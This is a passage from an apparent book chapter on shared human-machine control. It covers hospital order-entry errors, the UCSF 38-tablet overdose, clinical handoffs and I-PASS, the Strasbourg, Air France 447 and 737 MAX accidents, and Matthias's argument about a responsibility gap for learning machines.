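The Therac-25 acted directly on what the operator typed, whereas a hospital drug order passes through several people who each have a chance to notice a mistake. From the 1990s, many hospitals replaced handwritten orders with computerised physician order entry, in which doctors enter prescriptions on a screen. The software makes orders legible and can check them for allergies or unusual doses. Some studies reported that it reduced medication errors by as much as 81%.

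In *Role of computerized physician order entry systems in facilitating medication errors*, Koppel, Metlay and colleagues (2005) looked for errors that such software made more likely. According to Broder's *Study*, a news report from the time, they held five focus groups and 32 interviews and surveyed 261 staff at a 705-bed teaching hospital. They identified 22 ways the system could contribute to an error. Some arose because information was scattered across screens and systems, so doctors had trouble seeing all of a patient's drugs together. Others arose because the program's rules didn't match how people worked. For example, a screen listed the dose sizes that the pharmacy stocked, and doctors mistook these for recommended doses.

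Critics replied that the team had studied one hospital using a system first developed in the late 1960s, as American Medical News (2005) reported. Carolyn Clancy, who directed the federal agency that funded the research, cautioned in *Patient Safety/Quality* that the results might not apply to the wider industry. A more basic limit is that the study found new kinds of error but did not compare the total number of errors with the number under paper orders, so it can't show that the computer made patients less safe.

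A later review of error reports from six sites found the same types of problem in newer systems. Of 2,522 reports of mistakes in ordering drugs, 51.9% involved computerised ordering, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Med ordering errors linked to CPOE use*. Hospitals that order most of their drugs by computer will naturally have most of their ordering errors there too. The most common problems were orders that never reached the right place, wrong doses and duplicate orders, according to *Computerized prescriber order entry-related patient safety reports*. The reports contained enough detail to assign a cause in only 403 instances.

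### Two children's hospitals

In *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System*, Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005) studied 1,942 children transferred from other hospitals to the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh. Of those admitted in the 13 months before the hospital introduced computerised ordering, 2.8% died, compared with 6.6% of those admitted in the five months afterwards. When the researchers adjusted for other differences between the children, the odds of death were still about three times as high after the change.

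Han and colleagues described several ways in which the change could have delayed treatment. Under the old arrangement, doctors habitually ordered drugs on paper while a child was still on the way, so nurses could have them ready. The new system accepted orders only after the child had arrived and staff had registered them. Entering an order also took longer than writing one, which kept a doctor or nurse at the computer during the first minutes of a critically ill child's care. Around the same time, the hospital moved drugs from the intensive care unit to the central pharmacy.

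Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues (2006) found no such increase at a Seattle children's hospital that had bought software from the same company. In *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation*, they compared the 13 months before the change with the 13 months after it, covering 2,533 intensive care admissions. Mortality went from 4.2% to 3.5%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They credited careful design, preparation and support. Seattle had prepared standard sets of intensive care orders, which let doctors request common treatments together, whereas Pittsburgh had introduced its system across the hospital in six days without such sets.

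The studies also differed in which patients they included. Pittsburgh's covered only transferred children, for whom a delay on arrival matters most, while just 284 of Seattle's patients had come from another hospital. Mortality fell in that group as well, but the group was too small for a precise estimate. Neither study had a comparison group, so other changes at either hospital could have affected the results. Even so, the contrast suggests that the danger in Pittsburgh came less from the software than from the way the hospital rearranged work around it.

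### Thirty-eight and a half tablets

In 2013, a children's hospital at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) gave a 16-year-old boy 38½ tablets of the antibiotic Septra instead of one. He had a rare genetic disorder, took Septra regularly and was in hospital for a colonoscopy. Robert Wachter, a senior doctor at UCSF, interviewed the people involved and made the case the centre of his book *The Digital Doctor*.

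The error began when a pharmacist asked the doctor who had placed the order to change the dose to 160 milligrams, or one tablet. Salber (2015), reviewing the book in *Wachter's Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT*, explains that the hospital had set up its software to reuse the last unit the doctor had used. The original order was in milligrams per kilogram of body weight, so when the doctor typed 160, meaning milligrams, the computer recorded 160 milligrams per kilogram.

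AHRQ PSNet's *Weighty Mistake* describes how software for children's doses multiplies the prescribed amount per kilogram by the child's weight, then rounds the result to a dose a nurse can measure or get by breaking a tablet. The boy's order was for 160 milligrams per kilogram and each tablet contained 160 milligrams, so the software correctly calculated a number of tablets equal to his weight in kilograms, about 38½.

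The doctor and the pharmacist both passed over the system's warnings. Wachter said that doctors received 30,000 to 40,000 such alerts a month, according to WHYY's *Diagnosing digital difficulties in medicine*, and the software didn't distinguish a dangerous overdose from a trivial discrepancy. AI systems that issue alerts have since had the same problem. The doctor had just received the correct dose from a pharmacist, and had good reason to think the matter was settled and that the pharmacist would review the result. The pharmacist had asked for 160 and saw 160. Seegert (2015) reports from a talk by Wachter, in *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine*, that they saw the right number but didn't notice that the unit was wrong.

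The approved order went to a robot, which packed the tablets as ordered. The hospital had installed its robotic pharmacy to make medication safer and to give pharmacists and nurses more time with patients, as UCSF School of Pharmacy's *Robotic pharmacy aims to free the pharmacist, improve medication safety* (2011) describes. A person counting out 38½ tablets for one dose might have stopped to ask why, although nobody would have thought to list questioning the order as one of that person's duties.

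The nurse, who had worked at the hospital for ten months and was covering a ward she didn't know, wondered about the dose. GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) recounts that she considered asking the head nurse, who was busy, but decided against it. She scanned the bar code on a tablet, and the computer confirmed the dose. She then wondered whether the boy was taking part in research. His mother had told him to expect a lot of pills before the procedure, and he swallowed them all. Hours later he had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he recovered.

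The nurse had reason to assume that a doctor and a pharmacist had both checked the dose, and the scan seemed to confirm it. But a bar-code check compares the tablet with the order, so it can catch the wrong drug or the wrong patient but not a wrong order. The order, the package and the scan all repeated one mistaken entry, so their agreement was little evidence that the dose was right. The nurse's own doubt was the only independent evidence, and the three apparent confirmations outweighed it.

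Wachter told Seegert's audience that on paper the doctor would simply have written the drug's name, the number of pills and how often to take them. Paper would probably have prevented this error, but handwriting causes others. In UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015), Wachter maintains that patients are far safer with computers than without them. He wants hospitals to let any staff member halt a task that seems wrong, without fear of the consequences. UCSF changed its software and procedures after the overdose. In HealthExec's *The Digital Doctor puts Healthcare's Digitization on the Page*, Wachter recalls that UCSF also agreed to let him publish the case because its managers thought doing so would probably save lives. Therac-25 users had no such account of the accident in Hamilton.

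### Handoffs between clinicians

Digital records also changed how clinicians talked to one another. In the talk that Seegert reports, Wachter recalled that doctors used to gather at the nurses' station because the paper charts were there, and they exchanged information while they wrote their notes. With laptops, they could write alone, so the formal handoff at the end of a shift had to cover more of what people used to learn in conversation.

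Macauley (2012), in *Responsibility for Patients after the Handoff*, cites estimates that such handoffs occur 15 times in a typical five-day hospital stay, and that a first-year doctor takes part in more than 300 a month. They became more frequent in the United States after 2003, when the body that accredits medical training limited trainees' working hours. Tired doctors make mistakes, but shorter shifts mean that more patients pass to someone who has never met them. In one study that Macauley cites, doctors giving a handoff failed to convey the most important piece of information about a patient 60% of the time, and they overestimated how well they were communicating.

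Macauley examines what passes besides information in a handoff, using a fictional patient, Mrs Wilson, who has dementia and has become violent in hospital. Dr Jones spends two weeks trying to calm her, first with daylight, better sleep and calendars, and then with a series of drugs until one combination works. A rehabilitation centre agrees to take her. Dr Miller then takes over, finds her barely rousable and starts reducing the drugs, which can increase the risk of death in elderly people. Dr Jones overhears this on his way out but says nothing, because she is no longer his patient. Mrs Wilson becomes agitated again, her pressure sores reopen and she loses her place at the centre.

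Dr Miller had taken over the duty of care and the authority to change the treatment, and her decision was reasonable on general medical evidence. But she apparently hadn't been told that the patient was on the drugs because everything else had failed, and she couldn't have learned this from a list of medications. Macauley argues that Dr Jones should have spoken up, since he still had knowledge that mattered to the patient after his formal role ended. However, Macauley puts more weight on the hospital's culture, in which a comment from a departing doctor counted as interference.

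Passing on more information is not a complete solution. Too much detail can hide the important points, and a new doctor who inherits every assumption of the last one loses the chance to question them. Dr Miller's concern about the sedation came from looking at the patient afresh, which is one of the benefits of a handoff. It went wrong because she had no chance to check her concern against what Dr Jones knew.

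### I-PASS

I-PASS is a handoff procedure whose name is a mnemonic for its five parts. Its developers designed it for trainee doctors in children's hospitals, and designers of other systems also use structured transfers. Mrs Wilson's case shows what each part is for.

| Part | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | The departing doctor classifies the patient as stable, unstable or a "watcher", someone who may get worse | Stable, but only on her present drugs |
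| Patient summary | The doctor explains why the patient is in hospital, what has happened since and the current plan | Pneumonia cured; agitation controlled after other methods failed |
| Action list | The doctor says what needs doing, by whom and when | Confirm the rehabilitation place; check the sores |
| Situation awareness and contingency planning | The doctor says what might happen and what to do about it | If she is too sleepy, reduce the drugs slowly and watch for agitation |
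| Synthesis by receiver | The arriving doctor summarises what they have heard, asks questions and repeats the main tasks | "Why is she on two sedating drugs?" |

The last part requires the arriving doctor to show what they have understood, which guards against the overconfidence found in earlier research. It also gives that doctor an accepted moment to disagree.

Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014) tested the procedure in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*. The study covered 10,740 admissions at nine children's hospitals in the United States and Canada. Each hospital collected data for six months before the change and six months after, and the hospitals started at different times. Trainees attended a workshop, practised through role play and received feedback from senior doctors who watched their handoffs. The hospitals also introduced a standard written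 document and a campaign to change attitudes.

Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable adverse events, in which an error harmed a patient, fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. Spoken handoffs still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

The hospitals did not assign patients or wards at random, so other improvements in care could explain some of the change. They are less likely to explain all of it, because the hospitals started the programme at different times, which makes it harder to attribute the improvement to one outside event. Harm that better care could not have prevented also hardly changed (3.0 and 2.8 per 100 admissions), as one would expect if the programme worked by preventing errors. But errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals. The study also tested the whole package, so it can't separate the effect of the five-part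 structure from the effects of the training, the observation or the attention senior doctors gave to handoffs.

Later results are mixed. In *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (2023), Starmer and colleagues followed 32 hospitals, including many that treated adults, and found that harmful events related to handoffs fell by 47%. The doctors reported these events themselves and knew that their hospital had adopted the programme.

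Two trials with stronger designs found better handoffs without clear evidence of better health. In both, intensive care units switched to a structured handoff one after another in random order, so that units still waiting served as a comparison. *Effect of Standardized Handoff Curriculum on Improved Clinician Preparedness in the Intensive Care Unit* (Parent and colleagues, 2018) found that clinicians in eight units less often felt unprepared after a handoff, but patients spent no less time in intensive care or on a ventilator. *Handoff improvement and adverse event reduction programme implementation in paediatric intensive care units in Argentina* (Jorro-Barón and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial in six children's units. Staff followed the procedure more closely, but the rate of preventable harm was about 60 events per 1,000 patient-days both with and without it. That result was uncertain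 enough to be consistent with a reduction of about a quarter or an increase of about a third.

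## 1988–2019: Airline pilots and flight automation

Airline crews hand control to a machine and take it back on almost every flight. Machines took on more of the work in 1988, when the Airbus A320 entered service as the first airliner with fully digital flight controls. Its computers process the pilot's commands before any control surface on the wings or tail moves.

### Autopilots, modes and flight computers

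An autopilot steers towards a target that the pilot sets, such as a heading, an altitude or a rate of descent. It repeatedly compares the target with what the instruments measure and moves the controls to reduce the difference. Autothrust controls the engines in the same way. A flight director makes similar calculations but only displays the result, usually as two crossbars on the pilot's screen, which the pilot follows by hand.

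An operating mode is a state of an automated device that determines what a command does. In one mode, an autopilot makes the aircraft descend at a set number of feet per minute, and in another it makes the aircraft descend at a set angle. The same knob may set both the rate and the angle. Some modes also change without any action by the pilot, for example when the aircraft reaches the altitude it was climbing to.

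In a "fly-by-wire" aircraft such as the A320, a pilot who takes over from the autopilot still controls the plane through computers. The pilot's stick sends an electrical signal, and the computers calculate how far each moving surface on the wings and tail should move. In older airliners, cables and hydraulics connect the pilot's controls to these surfaces.

The rules for this calculation are called control laws, and they can stop a pilot's inputs from endangering the aircraft. A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, if its angle of attack (the angle at which it meets the oncoming air) gets too large. Under the "normal law" of the Airbus A330, a larger relative of the A320, the aircraft can't stall even if the pilot holds the stick all the way back. If the computers lose reliable data, they switch to an "alternate law" with fewer protections, and the pilot has to avoid a stall.

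### Strasbourg, 1992

On 20 January 1992, an Air Inter A320 from Lyon hit a mountain while approaching Strasbourg in darkness and cloud, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The captain had 8,806 flying hours but only 162 on the A320, according to the Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993).

The crew had planned to approach from the other direction. When the controller warned them of a delay, they accepted a different approach and a shortcut under radar guidance, which left them less time to prepare. The captain noted that the new approach required a descent at 3.3 degrees. At a typical approach speed of 140 knots, that means losing about 800 feet a minute. The aircraft descended at 3,300 feet a minute instead. *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*, an analysis by the RVS research group at Bielefeld University,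 notes that the aircraft hit the mountain at 2,620 feet, where it should have been at 4,300.

The probable explanation is a mode error. A button on the autopilot panel switched between flight path angle and vertical speed, and both modes used the same knob and display window. A descent angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3", while a descent of 3,300 feet a minute appeared as "-33" because the display left out the last two zeros. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airbus A320-111* explains that a pilot who meant to set the angle could have set the vertical speed by mistake.

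The investigators couldn't prove this. They thought a misunderstanding about the mode or an error in setting the number was quite probable, and a fault in the panel was very improbable. There was some reason to examine the panel closely. Seven weeks earlier, the same captain had overridden the autopilot of another A320 when the plane's descent unexpectedly reached 5,000 feet a minute, and neither the airline nor Airbus could explain why.

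The pilots could have caught the error, because the panel also showed the name of the active mode near the number. But they had never flown together, they left out several required callouts, and both were concentrating on lining up with the runway. About 30 seconds into the descent, the captain remarked that they needed to watch it. About 15 seconds later, an automatic voice announced that they were 200 feet above the ground, and the aircraft struck the mountain almost immediately afterward.

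A ground proximity warning system, which sounds an alarm when an aircraft approaches the ground dangerously, might have given them more time. French law didn't require the system, and Air Inter hadn't fitted it. Early versions had produced many false alarms in trials in the 1970s. The airline had begun buying improved equipment for its A320s but hadn't installed any.

According to the Aviation Safety Network, an accident database, the investigators thought the design of the mode controls could have contributed to the accident. The Commission of Investigation recommended showing the chosen descent rate or angle on the pilots' main screen as well, and changing the autopilot panel so that nobody could misread the units. Airbus changed the panel to show "-3300" in full.

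### Automation surprises

Nadine Sarter and David Woods of Ohio State University had been studying such confusion before the Strasbourg report appeared. In *Pilot Interaction with Cockpit Automation II* (1994), they gave 20 airline pilots a simulated Boeing 737 flight with tasks designed to test what they understood about its automation. Most of the difficulties came from losing track of the active mode or from gaps in the pilots' knowledge of how the modes worked together. The pilots managed routine tasks well, but these gaps tended to show up in unusual situations when time was short.

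In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995), Sarter and Woods distinguished two kinds of mode error. With simpler devices, a person typically does something that would have been right in another mode, as probably happened at Strasbourg. More advanced automation can also change modes by itself, in response to a sensor reading or a limit its designers programmed. The pilot's error is then failing to notice and step in, which is harder to avoid because there may be no pilot action to check.

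Sarter and Woods later surveyed 167 A320 pilots, many of whom said the automation had done something unexpected or failed to do something they expected. The survey relied on pilots' memories, so it can't establish how often this happens, and most surprises end harmlessly. But it suggests that the problem wasn't confined to inexperienced or careless crews. The FAA and other authorities studied crews and cockpit automation and published their findings in 1996.

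### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Searchers recovered its flight recorders almost two years later. France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, used them to reconstruct the flight second by second in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

An airliner calculates its speed from the pressure of the oncoming air, which it measures with tubes called Pitot probes. The A330 has three heated probes, but at high altitude ice crystals can build up inside them faster than the heat melts the ice, usually for only a minute or two. The speed readings then drop even though the aircraft hasn't slowed down.

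The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in charge. The one in the right seat was flying and the other was monitoring. Times are in universal time.

| Time | What happened | What the crew could know |
|---|---|---|
| 02:02 | The captain leaves the cockpit | The flying pilot expects turbulence and would like to climb, but the air is too warm |
| 02:10:05 | The probes ice up; the autopilot and then the autothrust disconnect; the computers switch to alternate law | An alarm announces that the autopilot is off, but no message says that the speed readings disagree |
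| 02:10:16 | The flying pilot is pulling the nose up; the stall warning has sounded briefly | The monitoring pilot says they have lost the speeds and mentions alternate law |
| 02:10:36 | The aircraft is climbing through about 37,000 feet; the left speed display becomes correct again | The monitoring pilot has noticed the climb and asked the other to descend |
| 02:10:51 | The stall warning starts again and lasts 54 seconds; the flying pilot selects full thrust and pulls the nose up | A voice repeats "stall" and the aircraft soon shakes, but the flight director indicates a climb |
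| 02:11:42 | The captain returns; the aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute; the stall warning stops | The co-pilots tell the captain that they have lost control and don't understand why |
| About 02:12:17 | The flying pilot lowers the nose; the stall warning restarts | The correct action seems to have set off an alarm |
| 02:13:32 | The aircraft is still stalled | The flying pilot reads out an altitude of about 10,000 feet |
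| 02:14:17 | The ground proximity warnings begin | The crew hear "sink rate" and "pull up" |
| 02:14:28 | The recordings end | |

The whole sequence took 4 minutes and 23 seconds, but the original fault lasted only a small part of it. The left speed display was wrong for 29 seconds and the right one for about a minute at most. The monitoring pilot prolonged the fault on the right by switching that display to another source just before its own readings recovered. Roughly a minute after the autopilot disconnected, all three speeds agreed again, and from then on the aircraft responded normally to its controls but was stalling.

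The stall warning made this harder to recognise. To prevent false alarms, the aircraft's computers treated the angle of attack as invalid whenever all the measured speeds were below 60 knots, because the sensors need enough airflow to work properly. The stall was so severe that the measured speeds fell below this limit, and the warning stopped. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. At least twice, he reacted by pulling the nose up, which silenced it. The pilots had no display of the angle of attack, which stayed above 35 degrees whenever the sensors could measure it.

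The BEA thought the pilot's first sharp pull on the stick was fairly easy to explain. The autopilot's sudden disconnection had startled him, and icing had made his altimeter falsely show a loss of about 330 feet. It was less clear why he kept pulling. He may have been following his earlier plan to climb, or trying to slow down, since the on-screen messages gave a maximum speed but no minimum. The flight director may also have misled him. Its crossbars had disappeared when the speed readings became unreliable, then returned without any action by the crew in a mode that called for a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. This resembles the second kind of mode error that Sarter and Woods described.

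The BEA found that in earlier incidents with the same fault, none of the crews had used the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed, and almost all who heard a stall warning had considered it irrelevant. Yet they had stayed close enough to their intended path to avoid disaster. The poor diagnosis was therefore predictable, but the prolonged climb was much more unusual.

Neither co-pilot had practised flying by hand at high altitude, where small control movements have large effects. They had practised stalls in simulators, at low altitude, knowing that a stall was coming. Because autopilots normally fly the cruise, the co-pilots hadn't gained the missing experience in everyday work either, as Bainbridge would have predicted.

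There was also some confusion about who was in charge. The captain had implied that the flying pilot would replace him, although the monitoring pilot had more than twice as many flying hours and over five times as many on this type of aircraft. The monitoring pilot gradually took the lead without either of them saying so. But the BEA didn't find that a better briefing from the captain would have changed what followed. The monitoring pilot also had trouble telling what the flying pilot was doing, because it was dark and one pilot on an Airbus can't easily see how the other is moving the stick.

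Regulators had classified a total loss of airspeed readings as a "major" failure, less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The classification assumed that pilots would keep the aircraft under control, identify the fault quickly and apply the right procedure. On this flight, the crew lost control early, which made the fault harder to identify, so both safeguards failed.

### The case against Air France and Airbus

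French investigating judges dropped the criminal case in 2019, but a higher court later ordered a trial. In April 2023, the trial court acquitted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter. Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports that the court found the companies had made some imprudent errors but that there was "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash.

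On 21 May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal reversed the decision and convicted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter. The court held them "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each the maximum of €225,000, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). It reasoned that they could have prevented the crash by addressing known risks sooner, including iced probes and inadequate training, as Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash* reports.

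The dates in the BEA's report give this some support. Airbus and Air France already knew about the icing and had decided to change the probes. Air France modified its first aircraft on 30 May 2009, the day before flight 447 took off. But the European regulator had reviewed the same problem and decided not to require the change.

The judgment is compatible with the BEA's finding that the pilots' actions contributed to the accident. The BEA was looking for causes and explicitly didn't assign blame, whereas the court had to decide whether the companies were criminally liable. The companies can be liable for leaving pilots unprepared even if the pilots' actions were also a cause.

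The conviction may not be final. In *AF447 Flight* (2026), Airbus announced an appeal to the Court of Cassation, which reviews questions of law. Air France also said it would appeal, according to Štandard's *Air France and Airbus Found Guilty over Fatal 2009 Rio Crash* (2026).

### MCAS and the Boeing 737 MAX

The pilots at Strasbourg and over the Atlantic misunderstood automation they knew about. But most Boeing 737 MAX pilots had never heard of the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

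The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. When the nose is high, they produce extra lift that tends to raise it further, so the pilot doesn't have to pull as hard as certification rules require. MCAS corrected this by tilting the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. It activated only with the flaps up and the autopilot off, so it intervened only while the pilots were flying by hand.

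Boeing first intended MCAS for rare manoeuvres at high speed. That version activated only when both the angle of attack and the force from the manoeuvre were high, and it could move the tail by only 0.6 degrees. In 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, removed the force condition and raised the limit to about 2.5 degrees. The aircraft had two angle of attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. It could also activate repeatedly. If a pilot raised the nose with the electric trim switch, which adjusts the tail, and the sensor reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

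Boeing expected pilots to treat a false activation like any other unwanted tail movement, for which they already had a procedure. The US House transport committee found in its final report on the MAX (2020) that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. In a Boeing simulator in 2012, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted tail movement and described the result as catastrophic.

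In 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found another weakness in Boeing's tests, which had simulated only the tail movement. A faulty angle of attack sensor would also set off other alarms, such as a stall warning that shakes the control column and messages about conflicting speed and altitude readings. Boeing classified a false activation in normal flight as "major", the same rating as the loss of airspeed on the A330. Boeing's rating depended on pilots diagnosing the problem quickly.

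On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air MAX took off from Jakarta with a sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's accident investigators found that the captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before giving control to the first officer. The captain apparently did not explain how much correction the aircraft needed. The first officer made shorter corrections, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing 189 people.

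Another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the night before. With help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the electric trim and completed the flight. But they did not mention in the maintenance log that the control column had been shaking or that they had needed to switch off the trim, so the engineers and the next crew lacked the most useful information about the fault.

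After the accident, Boeing and the FAA reminded pilots of the existing procedure. In December 2018, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing changed the software.

On 10 March 2019, a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX shortly after take-off. The crew switched off the electric trim, as the procedure required, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the manual trim wheel against the force of the air. They switched the power back on, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX within days.

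Ethiopia's final report in 2022 attributed the accident to MCAS. The NTSB objected that the report should have given more weight to the actions of the crew, who had left the engines close to take-off power and hadn't used the electric trim enough to counter MCAS. Both factors mattered, but Boeing's engineers had underestimated the fault for several years, and the crew had only a few minutes to deal with it.

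### Who held which duty on the 737 MAX

Authority, information and duty were in different places.

| Party | Duty | What it knew or lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing | Design a safe system and describe it accurately | Knew about the wider use of MCAS and the slow response in the simulator |
| FAA | Approve the design and the pilot training | Its training officials didn't know that MCAS now worked at low speeds |
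| Repair company | Calibrate the sensor later fitted to the Lion Air aircraft | Did not detect that the sensor was misaligned |
| Lion Air | Record and repair faults, and train crews | Worked from incomplete log entries |
| Pilots | Recognise the fault and respond in time | Had no description of MCAS in their manuals |

The manuals left out MCAS because Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX, asked the FAA in 2016 to agree to remove it. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move their 737 pilots to the MAX without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if that training proved necessary. Describing the new system in detail could have made the training harder to avoid.

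The FAA had also long delegated some of its certification work to Boeing employees. This has practical advantages, because they often know the aircraft better than government staff do. But the House committee found that some of them had failed to pass important concerns on to the FAA. The agency was still responsible for judging the design, but much of the information it needed stayed with Boeing.

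In January 2021, the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the government by misleading the FAA officials responsible for pilot training. The department agreed to postpone the prosecution in return for more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines. In 2022, a jury acquitted Forkner, the only person charged, of fraud. His lawyers had argued that Boeing and the FAA were using him as a scapegoat. No individual has therefore been convicted of misleading the FAA, even though Boeing had admitted that two of its technical pilots did so.

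The Justice Department decided in 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal. In 2025, the department made a new agreement under which Boeing would pay or invest over $1.1 billion and avoid prosecution. O'Connor dismissed the case that November, writing that he disagreed with the department's decision but had no power to overrule it. Boeing had separately accepted liability to the families of those who died on the Ethiopian flight, so most of their lawsuits concerned only the amount of compensation.

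### Which flying skills fade

All three cases raised the question of whether automation had made pilots worse at flying. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested this in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). They had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation, graded their performance and asked what they were thinking about.

The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that hand-flying requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks, but an association among 16 pilots can't show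 that the wandering caused the decline.

Other researchers have found that hand-flying skills fade too. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann compared how accurately 126 airline pilots flew a manual approach in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings and so get little practice, were less accurate than short-haul pilots. The two results are compatible, since a pilot may become less precise and still fly safely.

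Surprise also makes emergencies harder to handle. In a 2013 experiment, Casner and colleagues gave 18 airline pilots emergencies they had practised in training. The pilots responded well when the emergencies came in the familiar form, but their responses were slower and more varied when the same emergencies came unexpectedly. This helps explain how the Air France co-pilots could have completed their required training and still failed to recognise a stall.

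### Changes to training and design

In 2013, the FAA urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often when conditions allowed. The same year, it adopted a rule that, by 2019, would require airline pilots to train in simulators for full stalls and for flying without reliable airspeed. Europe also introduced training to prevent and recover from loss of control. After its accident, Air France added high-altitude exercises and changed how captains hand over before a rest. The captain now names a replacement, who takes the left seat and monitors while the other co-pilot flies.

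It's harder to tell whether pilots get enough practice. In 2016, the US Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA didn't know how often airline pilots flew by hand.

European design rules since 2007 and American ones since 2013 have required new cockpit equipment to behave in a way that is predictable and unambiguous to the crew. The BEA also asked regulators to consider displaying the angle of attack, adding a visual stall warning and requiring pilots to switch flight directors back on manually.

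When the FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, MCAS compared both sensors and shut off if they disagreed. It could activate only once each time the angle of attack became too high, and the pilot could always overcome it with the control column. Pilots had to complete simulator training before flying the plane. A US law passed a month later required manufacturers to disclose more about such systems and required the FAA to review its assumptions about how pilots respond.

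### Automation's safety record

Flying became far safer during the decades when airlines automated it. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated that a passenger's risk of dying on a commercial flight was about one in 350,000 in 1968–1977. With Jan Reig Torra, he put it at about one in 13.7 million for 2018–2022, a period that includes both MAX crashes. More reliable engines, better weather forecasts, improved air traffic control and crew training all contributed, so one can't tell from these figures how much of the gain came from automation.

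Ground proximity warnings offer more direct evidence. In the five years before the United States began requiring them in 1975, an average of 2.8 American airliners a year flew into the ground under their crews' control, according to the FAA account. After 1978, there were no such crashes in most years, with one in 1985 and two in 1989. The numbers are small, and air traffic procedures also changed, but pilots' accounts support the idea that the warnings helped. Of 64 confidential reports between 1983 and 1991 from crews who had received a warning, at least 35 credited it with preventing an accident.

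Airbus's accident statistics also show fewer losses of control per flight in fly-by-wire aircraft than in the generation before them. A plausible reason is that their normal control law prevents the pilot from stalling the aircraft, though the newer aircraft differ in other ways too. Air France 447 stalled only after its computers had lost reliable speed readings and withdrawn that protection.

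## 2004–2026: The dispute over who is responsible when control is shared

After each air crash, investigators and courts disagreed about how to divide the blame, but there was always somebody whose decisions they could examine. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn would cause harms for which nobody could fairly be blamed. Philosophers still disagree about whether such cases exist and whether they would matter. Elish worries instead that the blame often falls on the wrong person.

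### Matthias's responsibility gap

Matthias starts from the premise that blame requires knowledge and control. With ordinary machines, somebody usually has both, because the operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator. The manufacturer specifies how the machine will behave, and an operator who uses it accordingly accepts responsibility for what it does. Common knowledge can serve as the manual. If you burn down your house with a candle, you are at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is, because people don't expect candles to explode.

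A learning machine upsets this arrangement because it changes its own rules after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a rover on Mars that photographs the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was to cross and uses these records to choose its route. The rover then falls into a hole. The operator on Earth didn't steer it there. The programmer can reply that the method was sound and that the rover chose its route using records it made on Mars.

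Matthias didn't think better testing would solve this. A neural network stores what it has learned as numbers that nobody can read as rules, so engineers have to try out inputs and watch what happens. If the machine keeps learning in use, those tests go out of date. A machine that learns by trial and error also has to make some errors to improve.

Human supervision isn't always possible either. The machine may work too fast, like a program that controls 16 lifts in a 90-floor building, or it may be needed because no supervisor is available. Matthias describes a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist to check each diagnosis.

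He also assumed that people would not give up such useful machines. Society would therefore have to find a new way to deal with harms that nobody controlled, or blame people unjustly.

The weakest step in Matthias's argument is from "nobody could predict this error" to "nobody is responsible for it". In another of his examples, a learning lift leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted that wait, but it could have predicted that some passengers would wait too long. Matthias dismisses such statistical knowledge because it doesn't guarantee that the machine won't err. But people are often to blame for taking a risk even when they couldn't foresee its exact result, as when a driver speeds past a school. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, saying that a manufacturer might be responsible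 for selling such lifts without a proper warning.

Matthias also mostly treats moral responsibility and liability together, although a company may have to pay for harm that was nobody's fault. He points out that societies already use insurance and taxes to spread the cost of accidents.

### Sparrow's argument about weapons

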